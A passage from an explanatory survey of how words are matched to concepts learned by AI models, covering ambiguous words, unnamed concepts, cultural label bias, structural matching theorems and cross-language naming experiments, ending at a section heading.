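# Matching Words to Learned Concepts: Ambiguous Words, Unnamed Concepts, Cultural Bias and Proposed Remedies

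## Words, learned concepts and three ways a match can fail

Word-to-concept alignment is the matching of words to the groupings that an artificial intelligence (AI) system forms from its data. An image model that has processed millions of photographs comes to treat some of them as alike, and a language model does the same with stretches of text. These groupings are the system's learned concepts. Inside the system they are only patterns of numbers. People mostly read them, refer to them and correct them through words, so each one needs a word from somewhere. ("Alignment" also has a wider sense in AI, the problem of getting systems to act as people intend. Here it means the matching and nothing more.)

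Suppose a system has sorted unlabelled photographs into groups, and a person labels each group with a word. The word "crane" fits two groups, one of wading birds and one of construction machines. The photographs in another group clearly have something in common, but the person knows no word for it. The person writes "wedding" on a group with white dresses and dark suits, but writes "festival" on a group of weddings where the brides wear red, because they have never attended a wedding like that.

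The sorting in this example is sound. Each trouble arises at the step where the words go on.

### How a model forms concepts that nobody named

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which computes one number from the outputs of earlier units. Training adjusts the connections between units until the network does its task well. In the process, the network learns to turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. A cluster is a set of items whose embeddings are close together. A network can learn this without names. For example, contrastive learning, a common training method, only pulls the embeddings of similar images together and pushes those of dissimilar images apart.

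A real experiment closely resembles the pile of photographs. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, took two networks that had learned from images without labels and obtained 3,000 clusters from each. The images came from ImageNet, which people had already sorted into 1,000 named classes, so the researchers could compare the machine groupings with the human one. On a scale where 100 means identical groupings, the two networks scored 40.7 and 37.3 against the ImageNet classes and 44.0 against each other. The two methods, though quite different, sorted the photographs more like each other than like the human labels. The gap is modest, and some of it may only reflect that both networks had three times as many groups as ImageNet.

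A cluster holds whole photographs, and most photographs contain several things, such as a wedding on a beach with a crane on the skyline. So researchers also look for concepts in smaller units called features. A feature is one measurable unit of a network's internal activity. The simplest kind is a neuron, a single unit in a layer. Another kind comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that represents the first network's activity with a few active features from a large set.

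Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the usual recipe. The SAE takes a list of numbers x from the model, computes a second list z, which can be longer than x, and then rebuilds x from z as well as it can. With x̂ for the rebuilt list, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term grows as the rebuilding gets worse. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and a larger λ pushes harder. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the K largest entries. The design is based on the idea that a whole dataset may span many concepts while any one sentence or image contains very few. In practice, many entries of z each track one thing, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, without anyone specifying it in advance.

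### How the words get attached

The oldest method starts with the words. People choose a list of names, gather example images for each, and train a network to predict the right name. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) explains that most public image collections began with English words, often nouns from the lexical database WordNet. The collectors then searched the web for pictures with matching tags. The names matter little in training, because most datasets label each image with a number and a separate file translates the numbers into English.

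That last observation comes from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images and their captions together. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both place their embeddings in the same space. It was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of N pairs, which gives N × N possible pairings of an image with a text. Training raises the similarity between the embeddings in the N real pairs and lowers it in the N² − N false ones. After training, anyone can build a classifier by typing class names. The text network embeds each name, and the classifier assigns a photograph to the name whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's.

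Automated description works in the other direction, starting from a learned grouping and finding words for it. Older methods checked a network's units against a fixed list of concepts, but Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that such a list may miss new concepts the model has formed. In the newer approach, a researcher gives a language model texts on which a feature is strongly active and texts on which it is not, then asks what the first set has in common. The answer might be "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". To check the description, the researcher can have a language model mark whether further texts contain that concept, then compare the marks with the feature's actual values. The descriptions are often too broad, and they can change with the prompt or the describing model.

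Someone who starts from a list of words will never notice a group in the pile that has no word, because they only search for groups that match their words. If they start from the groups instead, they will at least notice the problem when they can't find a word for one.

### Three broken assumptions

A plain list of labels works like a dictionary with one entry per concept, and it depends on three assumptions.

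One assumption is that each word has a single meaning. Polysemy is when one word has several meanings, and here the term also covers unrelated meanings that share a form, like those of "bat". "Crane" breaks the assumption both in the pile of photographs and in ImageNet, which has one class for the bird and another for the machine. Radford and colleagues noted that when CLIP's text network receives only the bare name, it has no information to distinguish the senses. Both classes get the same embedding, so every photograph is equally close to both. A baseline classifier in *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) scored 0% on the machines and 46% on the birds. The problem can also arise when a dataset contains only one of the senses. A well-known set of pet photographs has a class called "boxer". Anyone who knows what the set contains will take this to mean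 the dog, but the bare word could just as well mean the athlete.

Another assumption is that every concept has a word. An unnamed concept is a learned concept for which the language in use has no word or short phrase. Two milder conditions are different from this. First, a concept can be missing from a list of labels even though the language has a name for it. Laina and colleagues found separate clusters for indoor and beach volleyball, and ImageNet has no label for beach volleyball, although English has a name for it. Second, a concept can be "unknown" in the sense used by Peng and colleagues, which means that a researcher could not have specified it beforehand. Such a concept may be quite familiar once it is found. Truly unnamed concepts are harder to illustrate in writing because there is no word for them. DeVries and colleagues point to clothing styles, cultural events and household items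 that have no English word, which also shows that a concept can be unnamed in one language and ordinary in another.

Still, the milder cases show that a group can make sense to people without fitting any label on the list. Laina and colleagues showed people ten images from a cluster and asked which of two new images belonged with them. For clusters that mixed several ImageNet labels to a middling degree, people chose correctly about 97% of the time when the wrong image was randomly chosen from the collection. When it came from the most similar cluster instead, accuracy dropped to 72% for one network and 63% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. So people could see what the images in such a cluster had in common, but often couldn't tell them from similar images outside it. People generally did slightly worse with written descriptions than with the ten images, which suggests that a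 group can be easier to recognise than to describe.

(Some definitions hide this failure altogether. Peng and colleagues define a concept, for working purposes, through its description in natural language. That makes scoring possible, but a grouping that resists description then falls outside the definition. Here a learned concept is the grouping itself, with or without a word.)

The remaining assumption is that a label holds for all speakers. Label bias is a systematic slant in labels that reflects the culture, language or group of the people who chose or applied them. The standard example is "wedding". Doshi's Google post *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition* (2018) showed a classifier that failed to apply wedding labels properly to photographs of wedding traditions from different parts of the world. The classifier had learned from Open Images, a public collection drawn mostly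 from North America and Western Europe. *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022) reported a similar slant in CLIP and another in the language model GPT-3. When asked for the visual signs of a wedding, GPT-3 mostly specified a groom in a tuxedo. More data alone has not removed the slant. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) describes LAION-5B, a far larger collection of images with text, as dominated by English and uneven in its coverage of the world.

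This failure differs from polysemy because "wedding" means the same thing in India and the United States. The problem is the range of photographs that the label reaches. DeVries and colleagues point out that even an exact translation can bring up very different pictures. When they searched for images using English nouns and the Hindi equivalents, the results were visibly different. A stranger case in their data comes from Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from 54 countries, where the label "refrigerators" can cover pots and pans that poorer households use to cool things. The labellers went by what an object is for, whereas an image model has to go by how it looks.

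### Polysemy and polysemanticity

Polysemy, in which one word has several meanings, is different from polysemanticity, in which one neuron or feature in a network responds to several unrelated concepts. The word "crane" is polysemous, but the network separates its meanings cleanly. The best-known example of polysemanticity is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. No English word covers both, so a dictionary cannot explain the mixture, and anyone labeling the neuron has to use two labels or a misleading one.

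For several years most researchers believed that polysemanticity was widespread and that it came from superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. This belief was a main reason for building SAEs, but it is now disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of one open language model that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that neurons can be described concisely. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

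Others have tested a related property called sparsity, or how few units a model needs at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons as sparse as SAE features. A reply to Cammarata by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons for each piece of text. That complicates the idea that networks are tidy, though it doesn't directly show how many jobs a single neuron has.

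Part of the disagreement arises because some researchers study what makes a neuron fire and others study what it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, accept that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, but they found that it added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons pushes a language model towards the word "John" both when the text asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron looks mixed if judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John".

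### Why the match matters

An instruction to find every photograph of a crane depends on how well the system links the word to the right group. Explanations also depend on this match. "The model picked this picture because its wedding feature was active" is uninformative if the feature tracks tuxedos. Bad matches may affect audits most. If an auditor tests how well a system handles weddings using pictures found by searching for that label, the test will leave out the weddings that the label misses.

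Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, make the larger claim that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can even attempt to give the systems human values. They start with a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and nothing in the speaker's behaviour settles which. A machine's fluent use of a word therefore doesn't show that it has the human concept. They cite a classifier that attached the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. To illustrate the problem for values, they describe a child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after seeing someone pour the same amount into each. An adult and that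 child will struggle to agree on a fair division of juice.

The juice case supports something a little weaker than the claim. The child and the adult may well hold the same value, equal shares for everyone, and differ only over which glasses satisfy it. They can't apply the value together, and a similar mismatch would make it hard to instruct a machine to be fair. But the case suggests that the two problems could be worked on at the same time. The argument also doesn't require a perfect match. Rane and colleagues observe that two people can talk about apples quite well while one pictures a red apple and the other a green one, and that people repair larger mismatches as they talk.

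Researchers have tried three remedies. One-to-many mapping lets a word link to several learned concepts, or a learned concept to several words. Neologism learning adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. The third remedy is to have the system ask a clarification question before it acts when it cannot tell which concept a person means.

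## Theory: can words be matched to concepts one to one?

A clean match pairs every word with exactly one learned concept, and vice versa. The "gavagai" puzzle suggests that nobody could establish such a match by pointing. One reply from psychology is that the structure of a whole vocabulary can establish it instead, and in late 2026 computer scientists proved versions of a related claim. But the proofs require conditions that everyday words don't meet, and there are good reasons to expect that this won't change.

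### What pointing leaves open

Quine set out the puzzle in *Word and Object* (1960). The linguist can't settle it by pointing again, because any gesture towards a rabbit also takes in its parts and its present stage. Asking "Is this the same rabbit as that?" would help, because an ear and a foot belong to the same rabbit but are different parts, but the linguist must first work out which native expression means "the same". An encyclopedia entry, *Quine Willard van Orman 1908*, notes that the same native sentence could instead mean "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?" Speakers would answer yes and no on the same occasions either way, because the odd translation of "the same" makes up for the odd translation of "rabbit".

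Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, describes the result as a choice among schemes that count almost all the same sentences as true. Quine concluded that nothing settles what the word refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* covers several replies, including David Lewis's "reference magnetism", roughly the idea that some things are naturally better candidates for the meaning of a word, which favors rabbits over rabbit stages.

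An easier puzzle often goes by the same name. "Gavagai" might mean the rabbit, its long ears, the colour of its fur or the grass it is eating. The linguist can tell these meanings apart by waiting for other examples, such as a rabbit of a different colour or one on bare ground. People who label clusters of photographs mostly face this easier puzzle. If a "wolf" cluster actually groups photographs of snow, testing a photograph of a wolf on sand will reveal the mistake. Whether a cluster contains rabbits or rabbit stages makes no difference to them, since the same photographs show both.

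### Matching by structure

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, proposed a way to solve the easier puzzle without pointing. Texts and photographs come from the same world, so things that look alike also tend to appear in similar sentences. If each concept has its own pattern of similarities to all the others, the pattern for the word "rabbit" should resemble the pattern for pictures of rabbits.

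The method starts with n concepts that occur in both systems. For each system, it uses a similarity matrix, an n × n table of how similar the embeddings of each pair of concepts are. A mapping assigns each word to a different image concept. Of the n! possible mappings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), only one is correct. To score a mapping, the method reorders the image matrix according to the mapping and calculates its Spearman correlation with the word matrix. This correlation ranks the pairs in each matrix by similarity and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The method picks the mapping with the highest score.

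This example uses four concepts and invented numbers. Four concepts give 4! = 24 mappings and six pairs to compare. The last three columns show the image similarities that three of the mappings match to each pair of words.

| Pair of words | Word similarity | Correct mapping | "Rabbit" and "car" swapped | "Rabbit" and "fox" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit, fox | .8 | .7 | .1 | .7 |
| rabbit, grass | .6 | .5 | .4 | .6 |
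| fox, grass | .4 | .6 | .6 | .5 |
| grass, car | .3 | .4 | .5 | .4 |
| fox, car | .2 | .1 | .7 | .2 |
| rabbit, car | .1 | .2 | .2 | .1 |
| **Spearman correlation** | | **.89** | **−.37** | **1.00** |

For six pairs without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/210, where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Under the correct mapping, four pairs are one rank out, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is .89. Swapping "rabbit" and "car" raises Σd² to 48 and lowers the correlation to −.37, so the method rejects that mapping. But swapping "rabbit" and "fox" gives a perfect correlation, so the method wrongly matches the word "rabbit" to the photographs of foxes. In these invented data, the texts link grass more strongly with rabbits than with foxes, and the photographs do the reverse.

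Roads and Love call a mapping misleading if it is wrong but scores higher than the correct one. Misleading mappings should become rarer as the vocabulary grows, because four concepts give only 6 similarities to compare and 300 give 44,850. To test this, they used concepts whose correct mapping they knew, drew up to 10,000 random mappings at each level of accuracy, and checked whether the more accurate mappings scored higher. The correlation between score and accuracy was .16 with 10 concepts, .67 with 30, .96 with 100 and .98 with 300.

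Swapping two concepts within a group, such as a pear and an apple, also lowered the score less than swapping concepts across groups, such as a pear and a violin (0.16% versus 1.31% on average). Matching for small vocabularies can be improved by adding a third system built from sounds, or by choosing the words that children learn earliest, which proved easier to match than random words. The result for early words fits the idea that children start with words whose relations to each other are distinctive, though it doesn't show that children learn this way.

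The figure of .98 means that the score is a good guide to accuracy once there are enough concepts. It is not a success rate for finding the best mapping, a search that Roads and Love left to others. For 300 concepts, the number of candidate mappings has more than 600 digits.

### One partner each, by construction

A deeper limit is that Roads and Love used only concepts that both systems shared and gave each one a single-word label, so every word had exactly one partner from the start. The test therefore excluded unnamed concepts, and it could represent an ambiguous word like "crane" only as a single point in the word space, somewhere between words related to wading birds and those related to building sites.

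Most of the embeddings also came from annotated data. The image system learned from records of which labels occur together in about nine million photographs, not from pixels, so the images were already divided up by words before the matching began. The researchers also tested a network that had learned from pixels without labels, and it still gave fairly good results, but the ImageNet classes determined which picture stood for which concept.

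Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, measured how much polysemy reduces the accuracy of matching images to words. For each concept, they averaged the embeddings of many photographs and, separately, the embeddings of its name across Wikipedia sentences. They used some of these known pairs to find the rotation that best maps the image space onto the word space. They then rotated the remaining image concepts and checked whether the right name was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates. The best combination of models succeeded for 64% of the concepts, compared with less than 1% for chance and other simple baselines.

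That combination succeeded 57.2% of the time for names with one meaning, 39.6% for names with two or three, and 25.4% for names with four or more. Li and colleagues had predicted this drop, because a single embedding for a word averages over its senses. Each group held only about a hundred names, but the same trend appeared with every combination of models. The true drop may well be larger, since they had removed every name shared by two image classes, such as "crane".

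### The convergence view

A bolder idea behind this work is that separately trained models come to share one representation of the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues named this the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, after Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows of real things. They conjectured that networks' representations converge as the networks grow and train on more data, whether they learn from text, images or sound. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They found each image's ten nearest neighbours among the images and its caption's ten nearest among the captions, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both sets. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

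Convergence would be good news for matching, because every learned concept in an image model would then have a counterpart in a language model. But a counterpart in a language model isn't yet a word. The model may well represent something that takes a paragraph to describe. (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who argue for coining new words for machine concepts, likewise doubt that convergence makes them unnecessary.)

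The hypothesis revived the search that Roads and Love had left open. Li and colleagues had tried several algorithms that match the two spaces without known pairs, and all had failed. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, succeeded on small problems. They treated the task as a quadratic assignment problem, which means finding the one-to-one mapping π that minimises the total mismatch Σ l(X_ij, Y_π(i)π(j)), where X and Y hold the pairwise similarities among images and words and l measures how far two entries differ. Such problems are extremely hard in general, and a nearly optimal answer can be almost useless. On one set of ten classes, a solver that failed to reach the optimum matched 38% correctly, while their own solver always found the optimum and matched all ten.

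With ten everyday classes, the best vision model reached 80% accuracy on one dataset and 100% on another, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. For the larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues also chose the classes that were already best aligned, which requires knowing the correct answer. Those results therefore show only that some large sets can be matched. They also built a classifier without any labelled images by clustering photographs and matching the clusters to words. It was right 51.1% of the time on ten classes. Abstract concepts such as "freedom of speech" may have no visual counterpart.

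Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, reran the original test with far more items to choose neighbours from. An image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% among 15 million. The overlap between pairs of vision models, and between pairs of language models, fell much less. In a small collection, two models can agree simply because nothing closer is available. In a large one, they can make different but reasonable choices. For example, an image model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

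The agreement that remains is coarse. Image and text models reached 83–92% of the agreement that vision models reach among themselves on a measure dominated by the broadest differences, but only 51–58% on one that grades the full ordering of similarities. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. If this is right, "car" may have a clear match in both kinds of model, while a finer grouping, such as cars seen from a particular angle, has none in text models.

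Koepke and colleagues also tested the one-to-one pairing, since a photograph can have many good captions and a caption can fit many photographs. The usual scores fell when they added more captions per image or more images per caption. They attribute the drop mostly to a flaw in the measure, which does not distinguish real disagreement from a difference in the number of items on each side. Earlier evidence for convergence came from whole groups of stimuli, but *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) showed that choosing particular images can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language.

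A rival version of the hypothesis is more favourable to matching words with concepts than the original. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models of every kind converge towards the structure of language rather than towards a neutral picture of the world. If so, image models would gradually adopt the divisions that language makes. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that there are stable differences in fine structure between images and text.

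### What the 2026 theorems require

In October 2026 the hypothesis gained a proof for one family of models. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn from pairs of inputs that count as two views of the same thing. Training pulls the embeddings in each pair together, and an added term stops the network from giving every input the same embedding. Their theorem has four conditions:

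1. The world has a finite number of states.
2. Each medium, such as text or photographs, renders every state, and no two states come out the same.
3. The training pairs connect the same states, equally often, in every medium.
4. Every network reaches the best possible solution on unlimited data, and that solution is unique apart from rotation.

Then there is one embedding h of the world that all the networks learn, each in its own orientation. If g_m(z) is the way medium m renders state z, the network f_m for that medium satisfies

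f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h(z)

where Q_m is a rotation (reflections count as rotations here). The proof is short. Since each medium only gives the states different names, every network is solving the same problem. The theorem doesn't supply the rotation between two media, but k matched pairs are generally enough to fix it when an embedding has k numbers.

The second condition matters most for words. An extended version lets a state have many renderings, such as differently worded captions, as long as the paired captions share a scene but not their wording. This allows synonyms but not ambiguous words, because each rendering must still determine its state, and the bare word "crane" doesn't. Whole captions have a milder form of this problem, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that a caption covers only part of a photograph.

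They also prove what happens when the third condition fails and two media pair up different states. After the best rotation, the typical distance between matching embeddings is at most

(2√2 / δ) × ‖K₁ − K₂‖

K₁ and K₂ record how strongly the training pairs connect any two states in the two media, and the bars measure the overall difference between them. δ is the gap between the weakest pattern the network keeps and the strongest one it drops. Broad, well-separated patterns therefore align reliably, but those near the cutoff may not align at all. This fits the coarse agreement Koepke and colleagues measured.

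The theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models. They learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and Balestriero and LeCun show that this determines their representations at best up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch and shear the space, which changes how similar two words are. The structural method works only if those similarities are preserved. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that language models align with vision, though they do to some extent in practice.

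In experiments, the training pairs mattered more than model size. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on different descriptions of the same web images, shared 18.4% of its nearest neighbours with a vision model on the original 1,024-item test. The best language model tested, with 72 billion parameters, shared 15.4%. Both figures are low, and this test mostly detects coarse structure. A harder test was to pick a photograph's true caption from 1,000 candidates. With one rotation fitted on 30,000 pairs, a network of this kind trained only on web text ranked the true caption first for 46% of the photographs.

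A second paper by Balestriero and LeCun (2026), from November, proves a limit on any method. Take an image encoder that is already trained and fixed. For each text, work out the average image embedding that goes with it. This is everything the text can predict about the image. The theorem puts a ceiling on how well any text encoder can align with the image encoder, and the ceiling depends only on how much of the image embedding is predictable in this way. It needs few conditions: mainly that both encoders are centred and rescaled so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and equally spread. (A companion theorem, that some training pairs always reach the ceiling, needs several more, including a finite set of texts and perfect training.)

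Suppose that the images show cones, cubes and spheres in various colours and that the texts never mention colour. If an image encoder registers colour, no text encoder can match that part of it, however many labelled examples anyone provides. The same would be true of an unnamed concept if nothing in people's descriptions varied with it. But a concept can lack a name and still be matched, because a long description can often convey what no single word does. Single-word labels can therefore match less of what an image encoder registers than full descriptions can, and a small set of labels can match even less.

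Another November study, Murphy and Brostow's *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), compared 45 language, vision and mixed models by how their internal activity affects their output. For each word, they computed the direction inside a model that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to fit a single rotation from one model's directions to another's, and applied it to other words. In one demonstration, they took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it into a model that describes pictures, and added it to a photograph of a dog. The second model's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". Rotations also worked with image classifiers trained without text.

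This is strong evidence that common words have counterparts across models, and it covers the models' behavior as well as how they store information. But the study gives each word one direction, averaged over many contexts, so both senses of "crane" share the same direction. The study therefore can't show whether the bird and the machine would each match the right counterpart in another model.

### Why good languages keep ambiguous words

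In *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) give two arguments that polysemy makes a language more efficient, although it has so far looked like a defect that better data might remove.

The first comes from information theory. A listener's uncertainty about which meaning m a speaker intends, in bits, is the entropy

H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

If "crane" is equally likely to mean the bird or the machine, the uncertainty about its meaning is 1 bit. If the conversation takes place at either a marsh or a building site, and the setting makes one meaning 95% likely, the uncertainty falls to about 0.29 bits. In general, H[M] > H[M|C] whenever the context C carries any information about the meaning M. An efficient language leaves out what the context already supplies, so its words look ambiguous out of context.

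The second argument is that ambiguity saves speakers effort. If a language has a short word for one meaning and a long word for another, and the two meanings rarely come up in the same situation, speakers can use the short word for both. They save effort each time they express the second meaning, and listeners seldom get confused. The benefit disappears if listeners have to work hard to tell which meaning applies, but people usually do this quickly. Sometimes speakers choose clarity over ease. Pilots say "Alpha" and "Bravo" instead of "A" and "B" because avoiding mistakes over a noisy radio matters more than brevity.

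If the second argument is right, the easiest words should have the most meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues found that shorter and more frequent word forms had more meanings in English, German and Dutch dictionary data. Forms with more typical sound sequences also had more meanings in German and Dutch, but not in English. Among English nouns, verbs and adjectives, shortness, frequency and typical sound sequences were each associated with more related senses. The frequency result could also arise because words with more meanings get used more. Piantadosi and colleagues reply that frequency would then rise in proportion to the number of meanings, whereas it rises faster.

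The linguist Peter Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, calls their argument seriously flawed. They had presented it as an answer to Noam Chomsky's view that language isn't designed for communication, and Svenonius objects that Chomsky was talking about a biological capacity for structured thought. For labels, though, the origin of language matters less than the result, because speakers will keep reusing easy words if ambiguity saves them effort. The arguments show only that a language without any ambiguous words would be wasteful, not that every ambiguous word is useful.

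This may also help explain another result from Li and colleagues. Their best combination of models placed 64.0% of rare names near the right pictures, but only 24.7% of names among the 10,000 most frequent. They didn't separate the effect of frequency from that of polysemy, and the two probably overlap.

The efficiency argument assumes that speaker and listener have very similar expectations and are equally able to use the context. Two people talking at a marsh easily meet that condition, but a person who types "crane" into an image classifier doesn't, because the classifier receives only the word. The person can add the missing context, as pilots do with their longer names for letters, or the system can keep several possible concepts for the word until the situation makes clear which one is meant.

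## Experiments with people: naming, disagreement and learning unnamed concepts

The case for ambiguous words assumes that speaker and listener have much the same concepts. Psychologists have tested this by comparing speakers of different languages and speakers of the same language. The results matter for any label because, if people use the same word for different concepts, a system can match the word to one person's concept and miss another's.

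### Different names, similar piles

In *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), Malt, Sloman and colleagues showed 60 household containers to speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. The participants named each object and sorted the objects into piles by similarity. English speakers mostly called 19 of the objects "jar", 16 "bottle" and 15 "container". In Mandarin, a single name, *ping*, covered 40. The most common Spanish name, *frasco*, covered 28, and 14 other names covered the rest. The three groups differed far less in how they sorted the objects than in how they named them.

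So names don't follow perceived similarity alone. Malt and colleagues pointed to the history of each language, in which speakers extend a name from one object to a similar one, and from that to another, until the name covers things that look little like the first. *Native-likeness in second language lexical categorization reflects individual language history* adds that no single feature picks out the English "bottles" in this set. Shape, material and use all play a part, and native speakers keep adjusting the boundaries between such names until at least the age of 14. A model could therefore form a sensible cluster of similar-looking containers that doesn't match the names in any of the three languages.

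Later researchers found the same pattern in Dutch and French speakers, who named containers differently but perceived the similarities between them in the same way. *Convergence in the Bilingual Lexicon* describes a repeat of that work. The three main Dutch names (*fles*, *pot* and *bus*) covered 74% of the objects in the earlier study but 64% in the repeat, where *doos* (box) was also a main category. The names for a set of objects can therefore differ between samples of speakers of the same language.

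Perception partly depends on names, though. *One Label or Two?* reports on 60 English and Japanese speakers who rated pairs of objects, some with one label in English but two in Japanese and others the reverse. Both groups rated pairs as more similar when the objects share a label in their own language. On a scale where lower ratings meant greater similarity, English speakers gave those pairs an average of 3.84 and the other pairs 4.64, while Japanese speakers gave 3.86 and 4.62.

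A smaller experiment, described in *Neurolinguistic Relativity*, measured brain activity instead of opinions. In it, 14 English speakers and 13 Spanish speakers watched a series of pictures and pressed a button whenever they saw a bowl. The researchers compared responses to cups and mugs, one of which appeared often and the other rarely. Spanish speakers in Spain call both *taza*. In the English speakers, a brain response that occurs when a rare picture interrupts a series differed between cups and mugs. The Spanish speakers showed essentially no such difference. An earlier brain response differed between the two objects in both groups, so both groups' visual systems registered that the objects looked different.

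These results conflict with a strict reading of Malt and colleagues, but not with their main finding that people see much the same similarities whatever language they speak. A shared name makes things seem slightly more similar, but the shift of 0.8 points on a rating scale is modest, and sorting 60 objects into piles may be too coarse a task to detect it.

### Colour words and the limits of an efficient vocabulary

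The borders of colour words are easier to map than the border of "bottle", because containers vary in too many ways, while researchers can show everyone the same colour samples. The World Color Survey grew out of a 1969 book by Brent Berlin and Paul Kay, who argued that colour words follow universal patterns. According to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*, the survey covered 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers each, or about 2,640 people, and each person named 330 colour chips, one at a time. The results show where each colour word begins and ends in each language.

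The maps differ in how many words they have and where the borders run, but they aren't arbitrary. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, explained this as a compromise between two costs. A vocabulary with many precise words is complex. A vocabulary with few words loses information, because the listener can't tell which colour the speaker had in mind. An efficient language makes this sum as small as possible:

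complexity + β × information loss

Complexity is the number of bits that a word carries about the intended colour. It is 1 bit for two words that divide the colours evenly without overlapping, and 3 bits for eight such words. Information loss is the average difference between the listener's guess and the speaker's meaning. The number β sets the weight given to precision. Each value of β has its own best vocabulary, and together these form a curve that no vocabulary can beat. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real languages lie close to the curve. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* repeated the analysis with a new version of the model and got the same result, with most languages towards the simpler end.

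The pressure towards efficient colour naming doesn't seem to depend on human biology. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) had pairs of neural networks play a game in which one network received a colour and sent a message so that the other could identify it. The networks developed vocabularies about as efficient as human ones, as long as they had to communicate in separate symbols.

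The curve has many points, so two languages can divide the colours differently and both be close to optimal. Efficiency therefore can't show that one division is the right one. A model might likewise group colours in a way that is as efficient as the English way but has no English name.

One speaker may have no name for a concept that another speaker of the same language can name, which makes it hard to say whether the language has a word for it. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Hadza people in Tanzania were asked to name 23 coloured tiles. Every participant left some tiles unnamed, and on average they named about half. The most common response was "don't know", but the group as a whole gave each tile about eight different names. When one person used a single name for several tiles, 74% of those sets fell inside one of the colour categories that other languages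 have. Somali speakers named 88% of the tiles, and as a group they also gave each tile about eight names.

Colour might be a special case. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages, using word embeddings learned from text in each language. For each word, they found its nearest neighbours in one language and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were related to the translated word in similar ways. Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. Languages matched better when they shared a history, or when their speakers lived closer together or had more similar cultures.

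This is indirect evidence about people, since two groups can have the same concept of bread but write about it in different contexts. But it bears directly on matching words by structure, which relies on these patterns of similarity. Between languages, the patterns are most stable for number words, which few people would use to label a cluster of photographs, and least stable for the animals, tools and household goods that are common in image collections.

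### Speakers of one language

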